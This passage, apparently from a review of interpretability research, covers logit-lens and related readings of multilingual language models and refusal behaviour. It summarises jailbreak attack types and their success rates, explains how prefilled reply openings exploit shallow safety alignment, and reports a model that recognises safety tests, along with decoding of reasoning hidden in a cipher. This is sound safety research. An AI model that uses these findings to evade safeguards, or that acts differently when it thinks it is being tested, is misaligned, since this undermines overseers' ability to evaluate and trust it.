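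Japanese-trained models seem to behave similarly. Schut and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhong and colleagues, who found that the middle layers favored Japanese both in Swallow, which was later trained on Japanese, and in LLM-jp, which learned Japanese and English from the start. According to *The Latin Substrate*, the same group found that these models alternate between English and Japanese depending on the target language. Such a model might switch languages late when it writes French but not when it writes Japanese.

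### Latin letters before the native script

When a model answers in a language with a non-Latin script, the lens can show pieces of the answer in Latin letters after the English word and before the final script. Saji and colleagues call this latent romanisation. They had Llama-2-7B translate the French word for "door" into Hindi. Between layers 20 and 29, the lens intermittently showed pieces of "darwaza", the Hindi word in Latin letters, before the model produced it in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. They looked for this effect in Llama-2, Gemma-2 and Mistral models with five Indian languages, Chinese and Georgian.

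Their criterion was a probability above 0.1 for a romanised piece of the word. In the middle of a word they accepted any substring that was a token, some as short as "j", so accidental matches are possible. They chose the threshold to limit such errors. A count of English can have the same problem, because a fragment in Latin letters could belong to an English word or to romanised Hindi, and a measure based on script would not distinguish them.

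When Saji and colleagues asked for the translation in Latin letters instead of the native script, words of the target language typically became readable one or two layers earlier. Part of the apparent delay in changing language is therefore a delay in changing script. A study that compares when a model switches to Swahili and to Hindi, for example, would have to account for script before attributing any difference to how well the model knows each language.

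*The Latin Substrate* shows experimentally that some late components control the script of the output. The researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B on the same Hindi sentences in Devanagari and in Latin letters, then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the Devanagari run into the Latin one. Only a few heads made much difference, all between layers 20 and 30. Copying the five with the strongest effect at the first generated token changed the output to Devanagari in 36% of cases, and copying them at every token did so in 100%. Copying random sets of five heads did not have this effect.

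In the opposite direction, from Devanagari to Latin, many heads each had a weak effect, and no small group stood out. Producing a non-Latin script seems to depend on a few late components, while Latin letters are closer to a default. These experiments changed the script but not the language, so they don't identify heads that turn English into Hindi. They do show that late layers can determine an answer's script without changing much of its meaning.

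### When the last step fails

Bafna and colleagues propose that a model first solves a task in whatever languages it handles well and then translates the result internally. They use the term "translation barrier" for failures in the second stage, when the model has found the right meaning but can't express it in the target language.

They tested 400 words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu, each with 36 target languages. For every word $x$, $S_l(x)$ is 1 if the reading at layer $l$ gave the right meaning in any language except the source, and 0 if not. $F(x)$ is 1 if the final answer was correct in the target language. The share of failures due to translation is then

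$$\frac{\sum_x \big(\max_{l<L} S_l(x) - F(x)\big)}{\text{number of words with a wrong final answer}}$$

where $L$ is the last layer. Suppose a model finds the meaning of 75 words out of 100 at some point but translates only 35 correctly. It has failed on 65 words, and 40 of those failures, or 62%, happened after it had found the meaning.

Translation failure made up more than half of all failures for 78% of the language pairs in Llama-3.1-8B and 65% in Aya-23-8B. For Spanish to Marathi in Llama, it made up 91.1%. When the source language was Telugu, Aya-23's middle layers gave the right meaning for only about a quarter of the words, so most failures occurred before the translation stage. When tested on four language pairs, Llama-3.1-70B reached the right meaning about as often as the smaller model and translated it correctly more often, though translation failures remained common.

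The exact shares depend on the scoring. The middle layers have many chances to be right, in any layer and in 35 languages, while the final answer has only one. A correct Marathi synonym would also count as a failed translation if it was missing from the reference list, which came from Google Translate. But the method adds the final layer's token to the text at every step, so a middle layer that begins an English word of several tokens has to continue it after a Marathi token, which would make the middle layers look worse than they are. These errors go in opposite directions, and it isn't clear which is larger.

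Wendler and colleagues had already seen something similar with Estonian in Llama-2-7B. In translation, the readings concentrated on the correct English words and moved to Estonian only in the final layers, but the model ended up with the right word much less often than in the other languages. In the cloze task, it never ended up with the right Estonian word.

For most of the language pairs Bafna and colleagues tested, the target language's share of correct readings rose over about the last four layers. The layer with the largest increase was not correlated with final accuracy, so a slightly earlier or later switch isn't by itself a sign of better or worse output. When the switch fails, the correct English word can disappear from the reading without the correct Marathi word appearing. In a plot of English alone, this failure would look like a normal decline.

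### Changing the language by patching

Nearly all the results so far on the timing of the switch come from readings. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) compared readings with the effects of activation patching. Their main model was Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, numbered 0 to 33. They used the version without instruction tuning so that the results would reflect pre-training rather than alignment.

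They looked for sentences that the model translated well in one direction and badly in another, such as well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. They then reran the bad translation, replacing the hidden state at the last token of the prompt with the one from the good translation. They did this at one layer at a time and only for the first generated token.

The copied state might change the output by supplying the content of the sentence or only its language. To find out which, Qian and Scherrer repeated the experiment with a state from a different sentence and with the average over all the good runs, neither of which can supply the original sentence's content.

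The first effect was a change to English. The chrF++ metric scores a translation out of 100 by how many short sequences of characters and words it shares with a reference. At layer 15, copying a state from a translation into English raised the score against the English reference by 8.0 points, and at layer 16 it raised the score by 28.5. A state from an unrelated sentence raised it by 7.8 and 28.5 points, so the copied state supplied the language and essentially none of the content at this depth. Between 68% and 94% of outputs ended up in English, depending on the language pair.

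Content appeared one layer later. In a four-option reading-comprehension test, copying the state from a run in which the model had answered correctly gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Accuracy stayed at about 26%, roughly the level of guessing, when the state came from a different question.

Most non-English target languages took effect only around layers 22 to 24, and much less reliably. Copying a state changed Khmer output to Chinese in at most 44% of cases, Nynorsk (one of the two written forms of Norwegian) to Swedish in 12%, and Ukrainian to Russian in 8%. The order was the same in two other models:

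| | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Copied state changes output to English | Layer 16 | Layer 18 | Layer 13 |
| Copied state supplies content | Layer 17 | Layer 19 | Layer 14 |
| Specific non-English target emerges | Layer 24 | Layer 28 | Layer 24 |

In Llama the changes were gradual, and the choice of donor sentence already made a small difference at layer 13, so language and content are less cleanly separated in that model than they appear in the table.

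The lens readings for Gemma broadly agreed. When the model translated from English into Nynorsk, the total probability of English-only words such as "the" rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 at layer 33, the last layer. When it translated from English into Russian, the probability of Cyrillic tokens stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 through layer 23, jumped to 0.38 at layer 24 and reached 0.97 at layer 33.

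Both of these lens examples start from English text, so the English readings could come from the source sentence as well as from a pivot. Wendler and colleagues provide better evidence for a pivot because many of their prompts contain no English. The prominence of English function words seems to conflict with what Schut and colleagues found in Llama and Aya-23. Gemma may differ from those models because it was the most English-dominated of the four that Schut and colleagues studied. The conflict could also arise because Qian and Scherrer read the position just before a translation begins, where "The" is an obvious first word.

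Comparing the lens readings with patching shows two ways the readings can mislead. At layer 16, a copied state could turn the output into English, but in the run towards Nynorsk the English function words were still at about 1%. The numbers come from different runs and aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a state can influence the output language before the lens shows much of it. Conversely, from layer 24, distinctive letters in the lens readings distinguished closely related languages, Swedish from Nynorsk and Russian from Ukrainian, but copying the state at that layer hardly changed which of the two the model wrote. A state copied from a translation into English still changed most outputs.

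Qian and Scherrer point out that the missing information may be at other token positions or spread across several layers. The prompt also contained five example translations in the original language, and the model could still attend to them after the copied state had taken effect. Their patching is therefore evidence that the middle layers help cause a change to English. It also shows roughly how deep in the model the late switch to a particular other language happens, but it gives only weak control over that switch.

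### The switch in harmless text

"Late" means the last five layers in Wendler and colleagues' plots, about the last four in Bafna and colleagues' data, and the last four to ten in Qian and Scherrer's patching. The studies used different models and measured different things, so we can't infer a common switching point from these depths.

They do agree that the switch is an ordinary part of writing in a non-pivot language. The models in these experiments translated words for flowers and doors, filled gaps in sentences and wrote about boats. None of the tasks required a model to decide whether to refuse, and the Gemma model whose layers Qian and Scherrer mapped had no instruction tuning. We should therefore expect a late language switch in any reply in a language other than the pivot, whether or not it is jailbroken. A refusal in French presumably goes through the same switch, because its words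 also have to be French by the last layer.

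## What a lens reading can and cannot show

A reading from the middle of a network is hard to check because researchers usually have no independent way of knowing what the hidden state contains. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, made such a check possible. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out its intermediate steps before it answers, to write those steps in a simple letter-substitution cipher. Its final answers stayed in plain English. Because Fang and Marks could decode the steps, they could compare each lens reading with the word the model was writing in cipher.

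### Reading encoded reasoning

The model correctly answered 72% of 50 questions that each required two intermediate facts. For example, naming the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born required identifying Sally Ride and then California.

For every encoded word, Fang and Marks checked whether the logit lens gave the English equivalent of the word the model was completing. Accuracy was low at layer 40 of 80 and peaked around layer 58. For a question about the US president in 1905, the readings at layer 40 were mostly fragments such as "ahoma" and "opsis", with an occasional "President" or "Roosevelt". At layer 60, they contained most of the important words in the reasoning, including "capital", "born" and "Albany".

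Fang and Marks then tried to recover whole passages. They took the top token at each position, dropped repeated words and had a small language model rewrite the rest as a readable paragraph. A larger model graded how closely the paragraph matched the decoded reasoning. Paragraphs from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40. Averaging the logits of layers 54 to 62 added little, but keeping only high-scoring tokens from layer 58 helped considerably. All the questions followed a similar template, so the rewriting model could produce something plausible from a few words. To measure how much similarity the template alone produces, they also had the grader compare transcripts from different questions.

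This is good evidence that the lens can recover the content of text written in a form the model learned through fine-tuning. The model's later layers also still contained readable English while it answered harmless questions in cipher.

The test was easier than most real cases, though. Each encoded word has exactly one English equivalent, unlike a word in Telugu or Swahili. Fang and Marks also knew which layer to use because they had compared every layer's readings with the decoded text. Someone studying an unknown encoding would have to choose a layer by how sensible its readings looked. Fang and Marks caution that their fine-tuning may have left most of the model's intermediate states unchanged. A model that developed its own encoding during reinforcement learning might have states further from English.

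### Blank readings and absent ideas

A second experiment by Fang and Marks suggests that the model had probably already formed the relevant ideas by layer 40, even though the lens shows only fragments there. They ran the model on a text that contained only a name, such as Sally Ride's, and recorded the hidden state at the last token. They subtracted the model's response to random words to get a direction for that person, then measured how closely the hidden states in the encoded reasoning aligned with it.

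The similarity peaked where the encoded text discussed the person or state in question. Its advantage over a random control was largest around layer 20 and declined slowly after that. The concept was therefore detectable almost 40 layers before the logit lens reached its best accuracy. The two measures aren't fully comparable, because the directions covered only people and states while the lens had to recover every word. Still, a hidden state can contain a concept that the lens can't read.

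A blank reading needs a positive control, which means applying the same lens to a case where the content should be present. For example, *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) studied versions of Qwen3-14B that had acquired hidden behaviors through fine-tuning. Kutsyk and Zieliński wanted to know whether those behaviors also left a trace when the model read ordinary prompts.

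One version had learned to respond to numbers with the names of former German cities, and then began to bring up German nationalist history. Another added poisonous ingredients to fish recipes, and a third gave false answers to trivia questions. For each version, Kutsyk and Zieliński averaged its hidden states over ordinary prompts and subtracted the original model's average for the same prompts. They applied the lens to this difference and counted how many of the top 100 tokens matched a list of words related to the behavior.

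At layer 32 of 40, Kutsyk and Zieliński found 12 matches for the German model and none for the other two. The zero for the recipe model could mean that ordinary prompts carried no trace of poison or fish, or that the lens or the word list could not detect one. They therefore repeated the measurement with prompts from the recipe task itself, where fine-tuning should have left such a trace. This time they found 10 matches at the same layer, which makes the earlier zero much stronger evidence that ordinary prompts carried no trace.

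The control shows that the lens can detect a strong trace, but it might still miss a weaker one on ordinary prompts. The control also doesn't support the result of zero for the trivia model, because words such as "false" and "wrong" may be harder to detect than words for fish and poison. Results also depend on the word lists. Kutsyk and Zieliński included Chinese, Japanese and German terms because those languages were prominent among the top tokens, and an English-only list would have missed some matches.

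They also added each difference vector to its own model and tested it with 12 prompts that asked the model to describe itself. The German model named its hidden behavior on three more prompts with the vector than without it, the recipe model on seven fewer, and the trivia model on one fewer. Twelve prompts is a small sample, but for the German model the results of the reading and the intervention agree.

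A study that finds no refusal tokens in jailbroken replies would need the same kind of control. The obvious control is a refusal in the same language, read at the same layers and positions with the same list of tokens.

### Representational drift and the tuned lens

A lens can miss content if a model represents the same feature differently at different layers. Belrose and colleagues call this representational drift. The rotation in the three-token model was an extreme case.

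Belrose and colleagues looked for drift in Pythia 12B, an open research model, by measuring which parts of its hidden states tend to vary together. These patterns became less similar as the layers got further apart. The researchers could see this gradual drift only after removing two dimensions with very large variation, which dominated the comparison from layer 4 onwards. The pattern often changed sharply at the last layer, which is a problem for the logit lens because it decodes every state as if it came from that layer.

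When Belrose and colleagues gave GPT-Neo-2.7B part of a well-known paper's abstract, the logit lens produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21. They also found it unreliable on OPT-125M and the multilingual model BLOOM.

Readings can also be biased towards particular tokens regardless of the text. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's lens probability over many texts and compared it with the token's average probability in the final output. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two sets of averages was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a very small Pythia model and Pythia 12B differed by only 0.0068 bits. If the favored tokens are English, the lens will show too much English.

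The tuned lens corrects each hidden state before decoding it. For every layer $l$, it has a learned matrix $A_l$ and a learned vector $b_l$:

$$q_l = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \cdot \text{norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)\big)$$

The vector $b_l$ stands in for whatever the later layers add on average, which the logit lens sets to zero. The matrix $A_l$ converts the coordinates of layer $l$ into those of the last layer. Researchers leave the model itself unchanged and train only this correction, so that the reading $q_l$ comes as close as possible to the model's final output $p$:

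$$\min_{A_l,\,b_l}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q_l(t)}\right]$$

The sum is the KL divergence, and the expectation is an average over many positions in a body of text.

The three-token model illustrates both parts of the correction. Suppose the later layers add (−1, 1) on every prompt. The plain lens reads the state (1.5, 0.5) as "flower" with a probability of 0.67. The tuned lens, with $b_l$ = (−1, 1), reads it as "花" with the same probability. The plain lens would therefore show a late language switch even though the later layers added the same vector on every prompt. In the rotation example, the plain lens reads the rotated state (−0.5, 1.5) as "花", and a matrix $A_l$ that undoes the rotation restores "flower".

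In every model family Belrose and colleagues tested, the tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the text better. It also gave interpretable readings in the early layers of GPT-Neo, so those layers contained at least some of the information missing from the logit lens's readings.

However, the training objective makes the tuned lens a poor tool for finding when a model changes language. Suppose a middle layer represents the concept of a flower in one direction and Chinese as the output language in another. A correction trained on Chinese text can learn to combine them and output "花", even if the model doesn't combine them until 15 layers later. The English phase would then shrink or disappear from the plot. An early reading from the tuned lens shows that the final output can be predicted from the state at that layer, which can be true well before the model has computed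 the word itself.

A practical advantage of the tuned lens is that researchers could use the same lens before and after some kinds of fine-tuning. Belrose and colleagues trained one on LLaMA 13B and used it on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by fine-tuning LLaMA. On general text, its predictions were at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than those of a lens trained on Vicuna itself. On a collection of conversations about helpful and harmless behavior, they found no significant difference between the two lenses. The same lens may not work as well after a model has learned a new language, since that may change its hidden states more than chat training does.

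### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced a different correction, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Anthropic's companion post, *A global workspace in language models* (6 July 2026), presents the same research for a wider audience.

A Jacobian is a matrix of sensitivities. Here it records how much each number in the final hidden state would change if a number in an intermediate hidden state changed slightly. Gurnee and colleagues average these matrices over a thousand prompts and over many pairs of positions:

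$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad q_l = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \cdot \text{norm}(J_l h_l)\big)$$

The intermediate state is at position $t$, and the final state is at position $t' \ge t$. The reading therefore ranks the words that the intermediate state tends to make the model produce at $t$ or later in the text. Replacing $J_l$ with the identity matrix gives the plain logit lens.

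The tuned lens learns which hidden states tend to come before which outputs, whereas the Jacobian lens measures how a small change in the hidden state affects the output. Suppose a feature is always present when a model writes Chinese, but the later layers don't use it. The tuned lens could use that feature to predict Chinese words, but the Jacobian lens would give it no weight because changing it doesn't affect the output.

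In one of the paper's examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is asked to count to five and introspect deeply. While the model counted, the readings included "thoughts" and "consciousness", as well as "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the reply. In the last few layers, the readings changed to the next token of the output.

Gurnee and colleagues found the readings noisy in roughly the first third of the network. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, likewise treats the lens as most useful after the first third and before the final layers, which mostly encode the output token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, puts the most informative range in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 38–92% of the network's depth. If the same range applied to a 32-layer model, it would end around layer 29. Much of a late language switch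 could happen in the few layers after that, where the Jacobian lens adds little to the model's own prediction. Like the logit lens, the basic Jacobian lens also has difficulty with words of several tokens.

Averaging has a cost too. Gurnee and colleagues average over prompts in order to separate a model's general tendency to say a word from the way it uses the idea in one context. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it. They found such differences in four open models. They also show that the lens responds to a direction $v$ of length one according to

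$$\lVert J_l v\rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

The first term, $a(v)$, is the average size of the effect when the state moves a little along $v$. The second, $\rho_\tau$, measures how consistent the effect is across later token positions, and the third, $\rho_c$, measures how consistent it is across contexts. Both lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose a direction makes refusal more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half. The average size of its effect, $a(v)$, is large, but the effects cancel, so $\rho_c$ is zero and the lens doesn't show the direction. A document's overall topic is easier to detect because it tends to have a steady effect over many positions. A blank reading from the Jacobian lens may therefore mean that the model uses an idea differently in different contexts.

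### Readable words and words the model uses

A token can be readable through the lens even if the model isn't about to write it and doesn't depend on it. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens often ranked the input token first instead of any plausible next word. After "the cat", for instance, a reading of "cat" would show that the state still resembles the input token, not that the model is about to repeat it.

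The encoded-reasoning experiment has a subtler version of this problem. The lens could decode "Roosevelt" while the model wrote in cipher. The model may have selected the English name and then encoded it letter by letter, or it may have produced the cipher from a shared concept that merely lies close to the English token. Both explanations predict the same reading, so distinguishing them requires changing the English component. This test matters because, in the Gemma patching experiments, the readings could identify a language at a layer where copied states had little control over it.

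Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens by removing the directions in the model's hidden states that most influenced the lens's readings. Removing them also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output. This supports the tuned lens in general, but it doesn't show that the model uses any particular word in a particular reading.

The Jacobian lens offers a more specific test because it assigns a direction to every token at every layer. Gurnee and colleagues can measure how far a hidden state points along the directions of two words, swap the two values and leave the rest of the state unchanged. If the output changes accordingly, the model was using that part of the state. During safety evaluations, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the readings, apparently because the model recognized the situation as a test. Removing these representations could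 bring out harmful behavior that the model had not otherwise shown, which is much stronger evidence that the model was using them than the appearance of "fake" in a plot.

Readings can still be useful without an intervention. Belrose and colleagues report using the sequence of tuned-lens predictions across layers to detect prompt injection (malicious instructions placed in a model's input), often with near-perfect accuracy.

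### Token language and the language of computation

When a model reads and writes Chinese but a lens shows English words in its middle layers, many researchers infer that the model computes in English. The previous experiments gave one reason to doubt this, since a language-neutral concept may lie nearer to English tokens. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a second reason, which is that when a lens requires fitting, the language of the text used to fit it can change the language of the reading.

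They fitted Jacobian lenses on English text and on Chinese text, then applied both to the same hidden states from 80 prompts. On Ministral-3-8B they used two separate sets of 100 texts in each language, which let them compare the effect of language with the variation between fits in the same language. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which two lenses ranked different tokens first.

| Lenses compared on Ministral-3-8B | Layer 22 | Layer 26 | Layer 28 | Layer 31 |
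|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese, first pair | 100 | 85 | 66 | 64 |
| English and Chinese, second pair | 100 | 85 | 70 | 65 |
| Two English lenses | 8 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Two Chinese lenses | 10 | 6 | 2 | 5 |

The English and Chinese lenses gave different readings on 64–100% of prompts, while lenses fitted on different samples of the same language did so on at most 10%. Each comparison applied both lenses to the same hidden states, so the differences come entirely from the lenses.

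In Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on 51–80% of prompts, depending on the layer. For a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK, one lens gave "London" and the other gave "伦敦", the Chinese name for London, from the same state at layer 26. The English and German lenses disagreed on 29–80% of prompts, so lenses can disagree even when their languages share a script.

He and colleagues then checked which script was most common across the layers for each prompt. On 39 of the 80 prompts, it was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens. For these prompts, the choice of lens would determine whether a researcher concluded that the model was working in English or Chinese. This split was less frequent when they used 300 fitting texts instead of 100, although the top tokens still differed about as often. The split didn't occur on control prompts where both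 languages would use the same digits or names.

These fits used little text compared with the thousand prompts that Gurnee and colleagues used, and more text might reduce the problem further. But it would still contain some mix of languages, so a fitted lens can't show whether a Chinese prompt leads to English computation unless the result holds when that mix changes.

The same problem affects methods related to the tuned lens. He and colleagues used ridge regression, a standard way of estimating a linear map, to fit one correction on English text and another on Chinese. In Qwen, the two corrections gave different top tokens on as many as 94% of prompts at one layer. A Jacobian lens and a ridge lens fitted on the same English text disagreed on 49–92% of prompts, so the choice of method can matter as much as the choice of fitting language.

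To find out whether the different words reflected different content, He and colleagues divided each token's unembedding vector $w_v$ into features that many tokens share:

$$w_v = \mu + \sum_i z_{v,i}\,d_i + r_v$$

Here $\mu$ is the average token vector, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $z_{v,i}$ is how much of that feature token $v$ contains, and $r_v$ is the unexplained remainder. Each token has only a limited number of active features. The dot product of each part with the hidden state that the lens passes to the unembedding is that part's contribution to the token's logit.

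For the prompt about the UK, the same feature contributed most to "London" and to "伦敦". At layer 26 of Qwen, the two lenses gave different top tokens for 51% of prompts but had the same largest feature for 75%. When the top tokens differed, the largest feature was still the same in 44% of cases in Qwen and about 60% in Ministral. Many of the disagreements are therefore about which word to show for similar content, which fits better with concepts shared across languages than with a model that works in whichever language the lens displays.

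Across all features, the contributions under English and Chinese lenses match only partly, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.70, compared with 0.98–0.99 for two lenses fitted on the same language in Ministral. The features are also approximate. In six models, they reproduced between 72% and 81% of the tested logit differences with the correct sign and an error below half the original difference.

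The plain logit lens isn't fitted on any text, so this problem doesn't affect the Llama-2 readings in which "flower" came before "花", or the readings from the 720-sentence experiments in other models. Drift still affects both sets of readings, though. A change from English at layer 20 to Chinese at layer 30 could be partly due to the lens working better at one layer than at the other.

Comparing two runs of the same model at the same layer reduces this risk, because any distortion common to that layer affects both readings. For example, one could compare the layer 30 readings for a refused and an answered request in the same language. Comparing a model with its fine-tuned version is less reliable, because fine-tuning may have shifted the coordinates that the lens treats as fixed.

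## Refusal words across layers and across generated tokens

To compare a refused request with an answered one at the same layer, a researcher needs a number that rises as the model leans towards refusing. The usual method starts from two lists. Refusal tokens typically open a refusal, such as "Sorry" or "cannot", and compliance tokens typically open an answer, such as "Sure" or "Here". The refusal margin is the highest logit on the first list minus the highest logit on the second:

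$$m = \max_{r \in R} z_r - \max_{c \in C} z_c$$

Here $R$ and $C$ are the two lists, and the logits $z$ can come from the model's output or from a lens reading. If the highest logits in the two lists are 12 for "Sorry" and 10 for "Sure", the margin is 2. Raising only the logit of "Sure" would lower the margin.

Subtracting one logit from another cancels any shift that affects all logits equally. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from logits whether a jailbreak would succeed. The average logits of their refusal and compliance words were strongly correlated (0.979). They scored their predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guessing. On most of their data, refusal words alone reached 0.62 and compliance words alone 0.52, while the difference between the two reached 0.79.

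Their version of the margin averages the ten highest logits on each list instead of taking the single highest, which can reverse the result. Suppose "Sorry" has a logit of 12, the next nine refusal tokens have 2, and ten compliance tokens have 5. The refusal margin as defined above is 7, which strongly favors refusal. The averages are 3 for refusal and 5 for compliance, which favors compliance, although the model would almost certainly begin with "Sorry".

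### Late in the layers or late in the reply

A margin can change from layer to layer or from token to token, and "late" can refer to either. The model runs through all its layers for every token, so it finishes layer 32 for the first token of a reply before it begins layer 1 for the second.

Upadhayay and Behzadan's claim is about layers, while much of the research on where safety training takes effect is about positions in the reply. Evidence about one doesn't automatically support a claim about the other. A safeguard that fails in the last layers can fail at the first word of the reply. A reply can also open with a refusal and drift into a harmful answer fifty words later, and the cause could be in any layer.

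### "Cannot" before "I"

In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) tested a defense that changed how refusals appear through the logit lens. They fine-tuned models to write down the purpose of a request before responding to it. They then applied the lens to Llama-3.1-8B with and without this training and recorded the most common top tokens at each layer, separately for a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones.

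In the original model, harmful requests produced "cannot" in the earlier layers and "I" in the later ones. For harmless requests the most frequent token was "Here", as in "Here are the steps".

The order makes sense for a refusal that begins "I cannot help you", because the first token has to be "I" even though "cannot" makes it a refusal. A plot of "cannot" alone would show its probability falling in the last layers, even though the run ends in a refusal. Adding "I" to the list of refusal tokens would fix this case, but "I" also begins many ordinary answers. A fall in a refusal word's probability near the last layer is therefore weak evidence that the last layers have removed the refusal.

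After the training, the readings for harmful and harmless requests no longer contrasted. Both kinds of request produced tokens such as "first", "the" and "to", which match the stock phrases that open a statement of purpose. From these tokens, one might conclude that the model no longer distinguished the two.

Harmful and harmless requests still formed clearly separate groups when Yeo and colleagues projected the hidden states of layers 9 to 14 onto the directions in which they varied most. The model had also become much harder to jailbreak. For each case, the table shows the percentage of attacks whose replies a judge model gave the maximum harmfulness score of 10, and the average score.

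| Type of attack on Llama-3.1-8B | Success, original | Success, trained | Average score, original | Average score, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second model rewrites the request | 88 | 19 | 9.4 | 3.8 |
| Fixed fictional frame | 49 | 0 | 7.4 | 1.1 |
| Template with an optimized ending | 90 | 7 | 9.6 | 1.7 |
| Attacker supplies the start of the reply | 41 | 3 | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful examples | 71 | 0 | 8.7 | 1.2 |

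These figures measure harmful answers, not refusals. They are still hard to reconcile with the idea that refusal tokens at the start of a reply keep the model safe, because those tokens disappeared from the readings while the protection they supposedly provided got stronger. Yeo and colleagues suggest that the trained model indicates whether a request is harmful later in its reply, after describing the request's purpose. Refusal tokens at the first position are better understood as a sign of how a particular model words its refusals. A jailbroken reply and a reply that explains itself before refusing could both lack them.

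### A marker that turns refusal off

A second training experiment used the lens to compare the same model with and without one extra token. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) trained models to refuse hazardous biology questions unless the reply began with a special marker, which only the company serving the model was meant to be able to add. In a multiple-choice test, their version of Qwen2.5-14B refused 86.3% of the hazardous questions without the marker and none with it. Adding the marker raised its accuracy on these questions from 10.1% to 80.4%, about the same as the model's accuracy before the training.

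At layer 45 of 48, adding the marker lowered the lens logit of "Sorry" by 5.5 and that of "Cannot" by 4.7. Relative to a token whose logit stayed the same, "Sorry" became about 245 times less probable and "Cannot" about 110 times. The marker also raised the logits of some words from the hazardous subject, such as "virus", by 2.5. The correct reply in this test was a single letter, so "virus" became more readable through the lens even though the model was not about to write it.

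The marker appeared in both stages of training. The first stage trained the model on biology texts in which the marker preceded hazardous sentences, and the second taught it when to refuse. Lee and colleagues also trained a version with the marker only in the second stage. In that version the marker still lowered "Cannot" by 4.2, almost as much as in the original version, but "virus" changed by only −0.1 and "bacteria" fell by 2.7.

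So refusal words can drop without a rise in words about the subject, and a lower refusal margin doesn't predict what the model will write instead. The off-target replies in African languages are an example.

The marker causes the change in behavior, since nothing else in the input differs. Its position also matters. When Lee and colleagues put it in the user's question instead of at the start of the reply, the model refused 88.8% of the time, slightly more often than with no marker. The lens readings add less to the causal explanation because they come from a layer three steps from the output, where refusal words must soon become less likely than other words if the model is going to answer. The drop could have begun at any earlier layer.

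### The first few words of a reply

Safety training changes the beginning of a reply much more than the rest. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues measured this in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* by comparing a safety-trained model with its base version, from before it learned to follow instructions and refuse. For harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the KL divergence between the two models' predictions was about 1.8 at the first tokens of the reply and fell to about 0.5 by around the twentieth. They credit the finding to Qi and colleagues, who called it shallow alignment in 2024.

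Their explanation is that training corrects the model's prediction at every position, but an early token also affects all the predictions after it. The weights that shape the opening of a reply therefore receive a stronger training signal than those that shape its later parts.

A small divergence at later positions isn't a problem when the reply has begun as a refusal. After "I cannot help with", a base model would probably continue refusing too, so safety training has little to change. But if the reply has begun as an answer, the base model would continue the answer, and the trained model may do the same if safety training has hardly altered the predictions at that point. An attacker who can supply the first words of the reply can exploit this.

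To test the idea, Bach and colleagues lowered the logits of the tokens that the base model favored more than the trained model did, at every step of the reply. The success rate of attacks that supply the opening fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and scores on most ordinary benchmarks changed by at most one or two points. This is good evidence that the later part of the reply matters for these attacks, but we can't conclude much about refusal words from it, because the tokens that the base model favored most often were punctuation, formatting and common words. The intervention was also far stronger than safety training, raising the divergence from the base model to between 6 and 10.

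Fine-tuning that removes refusals seems to be shallow in the same way. When Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful examples, the predictions for harmful replies changed most at the first few tokens. In one of their examples, a fine-tuned model correctly identified a request as harmful when asked about its intention, but still gave an unsafe answer. A model that stops refusing after fine-tuning may therefore have lost little more than its tendency to open with a refusal, and that loss would occur early in the text, whichever layers are involved.

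### Five tokens into a jailbreak

If the opening matters this much, the margin at the first few tokens should indicate whether a jailbreak will work. Park and colleagues tested this on four models of seven to nine billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. They tried three types of attack on each model: a conversation that builds up over several turns, an automatically optimized string of text, and a fictional frame. They used 60 harmful requests for each of the 12 combinations, and a separate safety model classified 39.6% of the 720 replies as successful attacks.

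They calculated their margin from the model's actual output logits at each token, so this experiment tracks the margin across generated tokens rather than across layers. Over the first five tokens, the average margins of successful and failed attacks differed by more than one standard deviation, and the AUC was 0.77. The number of tokens before refusal words first overtook compliance words gave a similar AUC of 0.78.

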